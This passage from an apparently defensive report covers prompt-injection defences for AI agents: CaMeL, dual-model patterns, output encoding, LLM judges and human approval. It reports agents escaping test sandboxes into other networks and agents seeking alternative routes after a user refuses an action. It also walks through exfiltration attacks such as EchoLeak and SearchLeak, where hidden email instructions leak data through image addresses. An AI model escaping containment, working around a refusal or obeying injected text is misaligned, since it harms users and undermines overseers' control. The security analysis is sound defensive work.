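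Operators should also be able to halt an agent immediately. Stopping its process may not be enough, so the NCSC recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and cut communication between agents and the model. In the mail-assistant attack, a halt would probably come too late to save the first document, since software can find and send a file within seconds. A halt would help more if the attacker had emailed 500 employees and most had not yet asked for their morning summary. Holding outgoing mail for ten minutes would also give the operator time to cancel messages, but it would delay every legitimate reply.

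Sandboxes can also fail. The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them, and recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of the configuration. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that in 2026 several advanced agents escaped from testing environments and broke into other companies' networks, and that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. TechRadar does not attribute these escapes to injections, but an attacker who takes control of a capable agent gains its skill at breaking out. The employer can reduce this risk for a mail assistant by not letting it run programs at all.

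### Coarse permissions and harmful permitted actions

Least privilege can only be as precise as the permissions a service offers. If a mail service has a single permission for sending, the employer cannot use it to allow only replies within one conversation. The employer has to write a check for this itself, buy a product that includes one, or accept the wider permission. The update agent had the same problem, because the write access that let it install the patch covered the whole file system, including the logs it was not supposed to touch.

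Reviewing permissions one at a time also misses harmful combinations. Searching files and sending mail each look routine, but together they can leak a document. The Five Eyes guidance warns that agents may chain tools in sequences that nobody anticipated. An agent with 10 tools can call them in a million possible six-step sequences, too many for anyone to inspect. Rules such as the lethal trifecta help by ruling out whole groups of sequences at once.

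Even perfectly precise permissions can't stop an agent from misusing the actions its job requires. A fraudulent invoice could lead an agent that pays invoices to send money to a criminal's account, but the agent can't do its job without permission to make payments. It can also be difficult to tell which actions are safe enough to allow. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, calls for more research into proving deterministically that "low risk" actions by agents that defend networks really are low risk.

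An operator can still cap the loss. Suppose ordinary code limits the invoice agent to ten payments a day of at most £500 each, and sends anything larger to a person. An attacker who fully controls the agent can then steal up to £5,000 a day until someone notices. A list of approved payees would reduce the loss further, as long as the agent cannot edit the list and nobody adds an account to it based on the agent's summary.

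## Separating untrusted content from privileged actions

Least privilege limits what a hijacked model can do, but the same model still reads untrusted content and chooses the tool calls. Other designs split these tasks between components, so that the component that reads untrusted content never chooses a privileged action.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that developers of agents have to combine least privilege with defences that separate instructions from data. An operating system can restrict a conventional program to the files it needs because the program has a known purpose. But a language model has no fixed program. The same model can summarise a mailbox or delete everything in it, so developers can't easily list in advance the permissions it needs.

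### One model plans and another reads

Willison proposed the basic design in April 2023 and called it the dual LLM pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but is never given untrusted content. A quarantined model processes the untrusted content but has no tools, so it can only return text. An orchestrator, written in ordinary code, passes material between the two models and runs the tools.

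The quarantined model's answer may itself contain an injection, so the privileged model must not read that either. The orchestrator stores the answer as a variable and tells the privileged model only the variable's name. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of finding an email address in a document and writing to it:

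1. The privileged model asks for someone's address from the document.
2. The orchestrator gives the document to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `ADDRESS`.
3. The privileged model requests a message to `ADDRESS`, without knowing what the variable contains.
4. The orchestrator substitutes the stored address and sends the message.

An injection in the document cannot add a file search, because the quarantined model cannot request one. But it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, in which case the plan runs as the privileged model wrote it and the message goes to the attacker.

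### CaMeL: a plan in code, with labelled values

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, to close this gap. They described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, sets out how it works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
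2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. Where the program needs someone to make sense of untrusted text, the interpreter calls the quarantined model.
3. The interpreter attaches a label, called a capability, to every value. The label records where the value came from (its sources) and who may read it (its readers).
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

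Labels have to follow the data through the program. If the program computes a value $y$ from $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the natural rule is

$$\text{Sources}(y) = \bigcup_i \text{Sources}(x_i), \qquad \text{Readers}(y) = \bigcap_i \text{Readers}(x_i).$$

A summary that draws on a public web page and a confidential contract is labeled with both sources, so only people who may read the contract may read the summary. An injection cannot make the quarantined model remove a label, because the interpreter stores the labels separately from the text.

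### The mail assistant under CaMeL

Suppose the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, as in the original attack. The privileged model might write this program, where `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model:

```
messages = get_mail(today)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these messages", messages)
show(summary)
```

The outsider's message reaches only the quarantined model. It may well cause that model to output a request for a confidential document, but the request is only stored as text in `summary`. The program has no step that searches files or sends mail, so the theft fails however the attacker words the message.

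A more ambitious request is harder to protect. The employee selects the outsider's message and tells the assistant to reply with whatever information the sender wants:

```
message = get_selected_mail()
topic = ask_reader("What does the sender want to know?", message)
files = search_files(topic)
reply = ask_reader("Draft an answer", message, files)
send_mail(message.sender, reply)
```

This program already searches files and sends mail, so the attacker doesn't need to add a step. The message only has to make the quarantined model return the confidential document's name as the topic. The search then finds the document, and the draft reply includes its contents.

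Only employees may read the document, so the label on `reply` also restricts it to employees. If the policy for `send_mail` requires that every recipient be allowed to read the message body, the interpreter denies the call because the outsider is not an employee. Without that policy, CaMeL would follow its plan exactly and still send the document to the attacker.

The same policy would also block a legitimate answer to a customer if the answer came from an internal file, so the employer would have to mark which files customers may see or let the employee override the block. But CaMeL restricts the assistant less than the rule David C endorsed, which would lower the model's privileges while a stranger's text was in its prompt. CaMeL restricts individual values, so the same program could still file the message or put a reminder in the employee's calendar.

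### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines CaMeL's security as two properties. The first, control-flow integrity, means that the tools an agent calls, and their order, stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data may influence which of the plan's existing branches runs, but cannot add a branch. The second is that the system enforces its security policy on every tool call. The protection this adds depends on the policy, so a system with an empty policy has only control-flow integrity.

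*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a related property, noninterference, for a small programming language that can express CaMeL's labels. Let $x \approx_T x'$ mean that two sets of values agree on everything with a trusted label. In simplified form, a program $f$ then satisfies

$$x \approx_T x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \approx_T f(x').$$

Changing the untrusted data cannot change any result that the program treats as trusted. In the paper's email example, the program extracts a sender's address from a message and sends an email to it. An injection in the message cannot change the subject or body of that email. This reasoning does not protect the address, because it comes from the message.

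This guarantee is comparable to that of a parameterised query, but it depends on correct labels, a correct interpreter and a trustworthy request. If the employee pastes a stranger's text into the request, the text goes straight to the privileged model.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks, CaMeL was much more secure than spotlighting, repeating the user's request or limiting the available tools. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the drop in completed tasks was comparatively modest. AgentDojo suits CaMeL's design because its tools have clear names and return structured data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged 52 lines of code, with about five tool calls and four branches. Tasks that need much more complicated plans are a harder test of the design.

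### Six patterns and what each gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include three of CaMeL's designers, place the two-model design and CaMeL among six patterns for building agents. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an injection can still do |
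|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Any request the developers did not foresee | Almost nothing through outside data, which the model never reads |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Changing course in response to what it reads | Change the content or recipient of a planned message |
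| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no; code or another model combines the answers | Tasks that do not split into separate documents | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted text only by name, while a model without tools reads it | Planning that takes account of what the text says | Put false or malicious text into a variable |
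| Code-then-execute (CaMeL) | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Tasks that nobody can express as a program in advance | Change the values that pass through the program |
| Context-minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Answers that respond to the details of the request | Influence the query that the model makes before the deletion |

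The patterns differ in how well they meet the principle. If a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss, plan-then-execute prevents an injection in a calendar entry from adding a tool call, but the injection can still rewrite the whole email. Map-reduce restricts injections more. If an agent has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An injection in a file can still cause that file to be sent to accounts, but an attacker could do the same by submitting a fake invoice.

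A short list of permitted actions is not necessarily safe. In one of the paper's ten case studies, an assistant that organises files commits to using only two commands, which find and move files. An injection could still cause the assistant to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

How much a pattern reduces an agent's usefulness depends on the application. For an agent that writes software, the safest design in the paper has a quarantined model convert outside documentation into a strict description of the available functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. This conversion will probably remove an injection, but it will also remove the explanations and examples that make documentation useful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more optimistic about mail assistants, because the choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on untrusted data.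 That seems right for summaries and searches, but it is less convincing when an employee tells the assistant to deal with routine mail, because a colleague's request for the budget is then supposed to determine what the assistant does next.

The paper recommends combining patterns and building agents for specific applications. It argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models.

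### What separation leaves open

The quarantined model is as easy to inject as any other, so an attacker can still control what it returns. An injection could make it hide stolen data in a reply to an outsider, using characters that don't appear on screen. A policy that checks the reply's label for who may read it would stop this, because the label does not depend on how the data looks. But the policy would allow a message to a colleague that contains no secrets and falsely asks her to approve a payment.

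Data can also leak through a side channel, an aspect of a program's behaviour that an outsider can observe without reading its output. Suppose a plan checks the employee's mail for news of a lawsuit and opens a public legal website if it finds any. The web address contains no private data, so a policy that checks only the call's arguments allows it. Whoever runs the website can still learn about the lawsuit from the visit. The interpreter could treat every action inside that branch as dependent on the private mail, but it would also block many harmless actions.

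Policies are a weak point because people have to write them for each tool and each organisation. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without policies. They explain that any choice among the many possible policies would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results. Foerster and colleagues also left policies out. Both experiments therefore measured control-flow integrity, not the protection that would stop the theft in the reply example. A buyer who sees a good result for a CaMeL-style product needs to ask which policies the testers used and whether they match the buyer's own.

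Some tasks are also hard to plan in advance, such as debugging, where a programmer runs a test, reads the error and then decides what to try next. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that plan-first designs suit such long tasks less well unless the system can replan or pass back restricted feedback. Fides, a related design, lets the privileged model choose one action at a time but hides the tools' output from it. According to Foerster and colleagues, both Fides and CaMeL still have trouble when the untrusted data specifies the steps, as when a user asks an agent to follow the instructions on a web page.

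### Extending CaMeL to screens and teams of agents

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Such an agent normally looks at the screen before every action, which exposes the planner to whatever an attacker has put there. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, has the privileged model write a complete plan beforehand, with branches for the situations it expects. A quarantined model then describes the screen, another call checks the description against a condition such as "a cookie banner is visible", and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

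The plans were far longer than those for AgentDojo, averaging 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of each plan went unused on any given run. On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, CaMeL-NOVA improved the performance of smaller open models by up to 19%, but frontier models kept at most 57% of their performance.

CaMeL-NOVA also remained open to an attack the researchers call branch steering. They put a fake cookie pop-up inside an advertisement. The plan already had a branch for dismissing cookie banners, so when the quarantined model mistook the advertisement for a banner, the interpreter clicked on it and opened the attacker's website without departing from the plan. Policies are hard to apply here because a click at a given point on the screen might log in, delete a file or close a window. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's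 underlying code and using a second model to confirm the location, but they expect any such defence to work only some of the time.

Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent delegates work to two others, with each agent protected by CaMeL. The coordinating agent had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and have a notification agent send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinator treated this text as untrusted, and their plans did not change. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its privileged model read the injection and added the email.

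All three agents worked as designed, but the system still leaked the data. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels and keeps the labels attached. On a benchmark they adapted from AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The planted database entry shows that an attacker can deliberately exploit the gap left by protecting each agent separately, even though the measured difference is small. Even the unprotected agents resisted most attacks on this benchmark, so the results are probably a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly with the strongest models.

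Another limitation of CaMeL is that it may stop a program halfway, after earlier actions have taken effect, because it checks policies just before each tool call. CaMeLoT addresses this by verifying a plan before it runs, using temporal logic, a formal way of stating what must happen before or after something else.

Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's original designers, worked on both the screen and the multi-agent studies, so neither is an independent assessment. But both report serious weaknesses in the design, which makes their findings more credible.

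### The French and German zero-trust principles

The official text closest to this approach is *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, by Germany's BSI and France's national cyber security agency, ANSSI. ANSSI's *Jointly led international publications* dates it to 11 August 2025. Under zero trust, a system doesn't trust users or devices just because they are inside an organisation's network, and it keeps checking who is asking and whether they have permission.

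The agencies apply this to the model itself. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) reports that they advise organisations not to blindly trust the outputs and automated actions of a system that indirect injection may have compromised. (The article names the French data protection authority as co-author of the guidance, but it was ANSSI.) The two-model design likewise treats the quarantined model as controlled by an attacker and gives it no way to take actions.

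The entry for *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* in the AI policy database of Colombia's Universidad de los Andes lists six principles: authentication and authorisation, restrictions on inputs and outputs, sandboxing, monitoring and control, threat intelligence, and awareness. The document is not mandatory and prescribes no specific technology. ANSSI's short summary of it, published under the same title (2026), adds limited access rights, transparent decision-making and human supervision of critical decisions.

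A developer could cite several of these principles in support of CaMeL, which restricts what passes between components and checks authorisation before every tool call, but could also apply all six headings to a single model that both reads mail and chooses actions, by sandboxing it, filtering its inputs and logging what it does. The agencies warn that "residual risks may remain" even with full adherence.

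### Whether standards should require separation

The strongest reason to require separation is that an assessor can check it without guessing what attackers will write. For the mail assistant, the assessor would trace where an incoming message's text goes and confirm that it never enters the prompt of a model that can call tools. A filter's detection rate gives no comparable assurance. David C's preference for deterministic controls also supports requiring separation. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* treats separating instructions from data as a necessary complement to least privilege, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues urge both decision-makers and developers to prioritize agents built on their patterns.

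Security standards have also long covered dividing responsibilities among people so that, for example, the employee who approves a supplier cannot also pay it. NIST's general catalogue of security controls includes separation of duties as control AC-5. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites AC-5 in proposing a similar arrangement for agents.

In the multi-agent experiment, such a check could have gone wrong because an assessor who examined the three agents one at a time would have passed them all. A requirement would have to cover the whole route from untrusted text to action, including memory, other agents and outside services, which would take much more work to inspect.

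The loss of function is a serious objection, but its extent varies greatly between products. A blanket requirement would barely limit a customer-service bot with ten fixed actions. It could make a screen-operating agent nearly useless for some tasks, and coding agents would lose much of their ability to learn from what they read. Since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can be secured at all with current models, a strict rule based on their principle would in effect keep such agents away from untrusted content. Some regulators might welcome that result, but they should choose it openly rather than impose it through a technical clause.

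The tools are also immature. Foerster and colleagues write that making their design useful took as much engineering as earlier agent frameworks needed. Buyers without security engineers would depend on their supplier for the policies as well as the software, and a supplier that wanted few complaints about blocked messages would have a reason to write loose policies.

A standard could also lock in the wrong design. If a standards body had required in 2025 that every agent use CaMeL, the three-agent system would have complied, and its developers might have had to seek an exemption to install the repair. The BSI–ANSSI paper avoids this problem by prescribing no technology. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) also argues for principles, urging developers to apply long-established ones, such as least privilege and complete mediation (checking every access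 to every resource), when deploying agents at scale.

A standard could take a middle course by requiring separation only for actions with serious consequences, and by specifying the result instead of the design. It could list these actions, such as making payments, sending confidential data outside the organisation, deleting records and changing access rights. It could then require that untrusted content not determine whether a listed action happens, and that it supply the recipient, amount or content only where a deterministic control allows it. CaMeL with suitable policies would meet this requirement, as would a simple action-selector, and future designs could too.

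Under this rule, the mail assistant could summarise messages and save drafts with a single model, as long as its output could not trigger a listed action. Sending a file to an outsider would require the separated route. A coding agent could read and experiment freely inside a sandbox, but could not publish its code or use the company's passwords based on something it had read. The rule would limit functionality mainly for the actions where a mistake does the most harm.

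The list is hard to write. Beurer-Kellner et al. warn against treating email to colleagues as relatively safe, because an injected message could ask a colleague to approve something or ignore an alert. Moving a file to a public drive can expose its contents. The list would therefore have to describe effects, such as making confidential data available to outsiders, rather than name tools. When an agent works by clicking on a screen, the software often cannot determine what a click will do, such as whether it will delete something or dismiss a cookie banner. Such agents would need accounts that cannot carry out listed actions, at least until someone finds a reliable way to determine a click's effect.

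## Checking model output before other systems use it

Even when a quarantined model has no tools, other systems use the text it returns. A browser displays it, a database runs it as a query, or a mail tool takes an address from it. If the model has read a stranger's email, the stranger may have chosen that text, so the next system should treat it like anything a stranger types into a web form. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model "as any other user", because passing on its output unchecked is like giving users indirect access to the functions behind it. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, a government body, gives the same warning.

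Web developers have dealt with hostile input for decades, so most of the controls already exist. The right one depends on where the output goes.

### Web pages, code and database queries

Suppose the mail assistant's summary appears on a web page, and an injection makes the model include a short script. If the application inserts the summary unchanged into the page's HTML, the markup that tells a browser how to display the page, the employee's browser runs the script with the employee's login. This attack is called cross-site scripting. Output encoding prevents it by replacing characters that have a special meaning in HTML, such as angle brackets, with codes that the browser displays as ordinary text. The employee then sees the script instead of the browser running it, however the attacker worded the email.

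Encoding has to match the destination, because databases and browsers give special meaning to different characters. Encoding also removes headings, bold type and links, so developers usually allow some formatting through, and attackers can exploit whatever is allowed.

A parameterised query still protects a database if the developer wrote the query and the model supplies only a value, such as a surname. It does not help when the model writes the whole query, as in products that let people question a database in plain language. In an OWASP example, a user asks for a query that deletes every table, and the application runs it. In these products, the application has to limit what any query can do, for example by using a database account that can only read certain tables.

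OWASP warns against passing model output directly to a system shell, which runs commands on the machine. Encoding cannot make an arbitrary program safe, so an application that has to run code written by a model, as MathGPT did, needs a sandbox.

### Parameters of a tool call

A schema lists a tool call's required parameters and their types, and ordinary code rejects any call that does not fit. Range checks and allow-lists, such as the invoice agent's £500 limit and list of approved payees, restrict the values further. For a file tool, the code would work out the full path and confirm that the file is in a permitted folder, because OWASP warns that attackers can use paths built from model output to reach files elsewhere.

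In April 2025, Mattermost, which makes a workplace chat product, disclosed that its AI plugin lacked one of these checks. The plugin's tool for Jira, a task-tracking service, did not restrict which domains the model could use it to contact. According to GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, a list of published vulnerabilities, a logged-in user could use prompt injection to extract data from servers that the victim could reach. Mattermost rated the flaw's severity 3 out of 10. An allow-list of domains blocks the model's requests to any other domain, even if the model follows an injected prompt.

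### Links and images that carry data out

Blocking the assistant's own web traffic does not stop the employee's browser from fetching an image whose address contains stolen text. If the address points to the attacker's server, the attacker can read the text in the server's log. A link can send data the same way, but only if the employee clicks it.

The simplest control is never to display outside images. Checkmarx, a security vendor, quotes Google as saying that Gemini works this way. The alternative is to load images only from an allow-list of addresses. Websites often enforce such a list through a content security policy, which is sent to the browser and lists where a page may load images and scripts from. Microsoft (2025) says it deterministically blocked leaks through images after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported one, and then looked for variants.

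Browser controls can't block requests made outside the browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email made the research agent find private data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The request came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might have shown no sign of it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all their controlled tests. Preventing this leak requires checking each address before the agent visits it.

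### How EchoLeak got past Microsoft's checks

EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, is the best-documented failure of output checks in a major product. Aim Labs, a security research group, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. An outsider could exploit it just by sending an employee an email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains that the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved from the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats.

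The email was worded for its human recipient, and Microsoft's input classifier missed it. When the employee later asked Copilot about a topic the email appeared to cover, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. It then put the most sensitive information it could find into the URL of an image in its answer.

Two output-side controls should have stopped the leak. Microsoft's software removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only one notation for them, and the attackers used another. The browser's content security policy would still have blocked a request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to Microsoft Teams, and a Teams service would fetch any outside address it was given. The browser requested the image from Teams, and Teams passed the stolen text to the attacker.

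Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and the flaw became public on 11 June. Neither Microsoft nor Aim Labs knew of any affected customers. The public vulnerability record does not describe the fix. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) mentions changes that strip the overlooked notation and embedded images from incoming outside content, as well as reported options to restrict Copilot's external communications. The paper relies only on public information, so these details are less certain than the account of the attack.

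Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack that criminals could use against a language-model application. Willison sees it as an extended variant of leaks already found in a dozen products. Willison's description seems fairer, since leaking data through an image address was already a known technique, though Aim Labs had to get past several defences at once to make it work.

A year later, a similar attack succeeded against Copilot's enterprise search. *SearchLeak* (2026), by the data security vendor Varonis, describes how the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address and Copilot treated the search request in the link as instructions.

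| | EchoLeak (2025) | SearchLeak (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the instructions | An email from outside | A link to Microsoft's own site |
| What the victim did | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Clicked the link |
| Failure in the output check | Missed one notation for links and images | Ran only after the browser had displayed the image |
| Allowed service that contacted the attacker | Teams | Bing |

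In SearchLeak, Microsoft's software converted markup in the answer to harmless text only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by then. Varonis advises cleaning output as it is displayed and checking whether any allow-listed service will fetch addresses supplied by users. Microsoft has patched this flaw too and rated it critical, although The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reported severity scores of only 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

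Both attacks got past deterministic controls, the kind that David C prefers. Such controls are reliable only against what they check for. The link filter that EchoLeak bypassed looked for one known form of unwanted output, so it had the same weakness as a block list for incoming mail. A safer design displays only elements the developer has approved and treats everything else as plain text. Unlike a classifier's mistakes, the faults in these controls were specific, and engineers could find and repair them. Once the filter recognises the notation it missed, rewording the email will not help the attacker.

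Reddy and Gujral estimate, without running experiments, that a strict content security policy or an allow-list of addresses would have stopped EchoLeak, and that format checks on the output would have failed. Their view of format checks is too pessimistic, because a check that removed every image would have left the browser nothing to fetch.

### OWASP's instructions and MITRE's

In LLM05, OWASP recommends seven measures, most of which concern the form of the output. It advises developers to validate what the model sends to other systems, follow OWASP's general verification standard, encode output shown to users, match the encoding to the destination, use parameterised queries, set a strict content security policy, and log and monitor outputs for unusual patterns. Testers can verify most of these measures without knowing anything about language models.

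MITRE's *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", is broader. It applies to any product that fails to check that a model's output complies with the intended security, content or privacy policy. Of MITRE's four mitigations, the strongest is to run the model without privileges, since nobody can trust its output. The others are training on good and bad examples, separate components that moderate output, and "semantic comparators", which detect text that looks different but means much the same, such as a paraphrase of a confidential contract.

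MITRE's list does not include encoding or parameterised queries, so a team that followed it alone could buy a moderation product and still insert raw HTML into its pages. Following only OWASP's advice would block a script in that HTML but give little protection against a well-formed message that gives away a secret. The two entries complement each other, but OWASP's is the better starting point because its main controls do not depend on judging what a text means.

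MITRE's notes on CWE-1426 partly fill this gap. MITRE discourages people from using the entry to classify real vulnerabilities and suggests older categories instead, including those for code injection and faulty encoding. It says many flaws reported as prompt injection appear to be ordinary injection flaws in which the hostile input arrives through a model. Its AI working group wrote the entry in June and July 2024 and published it quickly, intending to expand it later.

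In practice the category is little used. GCVE's list shows only three vulnerabilities under CWE-1426, and EchoLeak, the best-known case of output checks failing, is not one of them. The main record, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), puts EchoLeak under CWE-74, a broad class for output that another component misinterprets. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, puts it under CWE-77, command injection.

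### A valid email with the wrong file

Suppose the employee asks the mail assistant to send a supplier the delivery schedule, but an injection in an earlier message makes the model attach the company's confidential price list instead. The assistant sends the price list because the tool call passes all the checks on form: it has every required parameter, the supplier is on the recipient list, the attachment is a PDF of normal size in a permitted folder, and the employee has the right to open it.

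Code can catch this mistake if someone has already recorded the relevant meaning in a form it can read. Microsoft lets organisations put sensitivity labels on files and prevent Copilot from summarising files with certain labels. A mail tool could similarly refuse to send a labelled price list outside the company. But many files have no label, and a label may be too broad. Two suppliers' quotes could both be marked "may be shared with suppliers", although neither supplier should see the other's.

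Searching output for a known secret also works well within its limits, and it was the only defence that held in the 2026 test of nine defended set-ups. Software can look for passwords and access keys in much the same way, but it cannot recognise every sentence that reveals, for example, a planned merger. Reddy and Gujral also suggest flagging long strings of random-looking characters, which may be encoded data, but this check would miss a leak in plain English.

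### A second model as judge

Checking whether the attachment matches the employee's request requires understanding both, so developers may ask a second model to approve each message. An assistant compromised by prompt injection may have written the draft that the second model reads, and the draft can include instructions for that model. If the second model also reads the original email, the attacker can give it instructions directly.

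The chance that an attack gets past both models is

$$P(\text{assistant fooled}) \times P(\text{judge fooled} \mid \text{assistant fooled}).$$

If the assistant fails in 1% of attempts and the judge independently misses 10% of the resulting bad messages, only 0.1% of attacks succeed. But an attacker can look for wording that works on both, particularly if they are versions of the same model. The judge could then miss nearly all of the bad messages and add almost no protection. Nasr and colleagues' attack on Data Sentinel, which uses a second model to test incoming text, suggests that independence should not be assumed, though it did not test a judge of outgoing mail.

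A developer can make the judge harder to inject by showing it only the employee's request, the recipient's address and the attachment's name. The judge might then detect that a price list was attached instead of the requested delivery schedule, but it could not detect a confidential paragraph pasted into the message body or a price list saved under the wrong name.

The judge should run after ordinary code has checked the recipient and the file, and it should only be able to refuse a message. That way, if an attacker fools the judge, the employer is no worse off than it would be without one. This is no longer true if the employer trusts the judge enough to drop the recipient list.

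## Asking a person to confirm actions

An employer that does not trust a second model to compare a draft with the employee's request can ask the employee to compare them instead. Before the mail assistant sends a message, the application asks the employee to confirm it, and sends it only if they click "approve". OWASP, BSI and the Five Eyes agencies recommend this for risky actions. The employee knows what they wanted, and filters and policies lack that information. But the control depends on the employee's attention, and people who face many confirmation requests tend to accept them without checking, which is known as approval fatigue.

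### Four conditions for a useful confirmation

A confirmation stops an injection only if the employee sees the real action, understands its consequences, has some reason to suspect it, and can refuse. If each condition held in 80% of attacks, independently of the others, all four would hold in about 41%.

If the assistant writes the confirmation request, it may describe the wrongly attached price list as the delivery schedule. More generally, attackers may influence what the approver sees. Many products also show the approver very little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of how agents ask for approval, found that most requests in commercial use display a raw command on a single line, and that some ask only whether to allow "this action".

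Even an accurate confirmation request may not show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review contributed to the harm in 105 of them. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The mail assistant has the same problem if it shows only a file name and an address, because the employee cannot tell from these that the file is confidential or that a competitor owns the address.

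Whether the employee has reason to be suspicious depends on the task. If they asked for a summary, a request to send a file is obviously out of place. If they told the assistant to deal with the routine mail, they expect it to send files, and the email that caused this request may not be on the screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 22 people supervise an agent on web pages with manipulative designs, such as pre-selected options. Supervision helped the agent avoid these designs, but 13 participants said they had to guess the reasons for its choices. The pages did not contain injections, but like injections, they steered the agent away from what its user wanted.

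An attacker can deceive the person who would be asked to confirm an action. InfoQ (2026) describes an exercise in which a phishing message persuaded an employee to give Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a plausible instruction that sent cloud credentials outside the company. The agent complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Asking the employee to confirm would have achieved little, because they believed the instruction was legitimate.

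Finally, a person's refusal has to stop the harmful action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is not a meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or become involved only after the damage is done. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for alternative paths after a user denies a request. If the employee refuses to email the price list, ordinary code should therefore also stop the assistant from uploading it to a shared folder. Confirmation does not stop attacks that never trigger a request, such as one that puts a false claim about a supplier's bank details in the summary.

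### What the Five Eyes guidance asks for

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends that agents carry out high-impact actions only after a person approves them. System designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, an attacker could use prompt injection to persuade it that approval wasn't needed.

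The guidance tells organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Its examples of actions that need approval are system resets, deletion of critical records and "network egress", meaning data leaving the network. It also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, which would have stopped the update agent that wiped its company's firewall logs. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and they want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high.

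These examples leave operators a lot of discretion. Every email to a customer leaves the network, so one employer could interpret the guidance as requiring approval for each email, while another could classify customer email as routine and require no approval.

The agencies do not specify how many approval requests a person should face, what a request should show, or how many bad requests approvers should catch. They recommend testing whether an agent can bypass human approval, but not whether the approver would notice a bad request. ETSI's standard and guide are better here, since both cover checking whether oversight works. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note that under the EU's AI Act, overseers are expected to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. They object that governance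 frameworks contain little about whether people can realistically do what is asked of them at each decision.

### What a high approval rate proves

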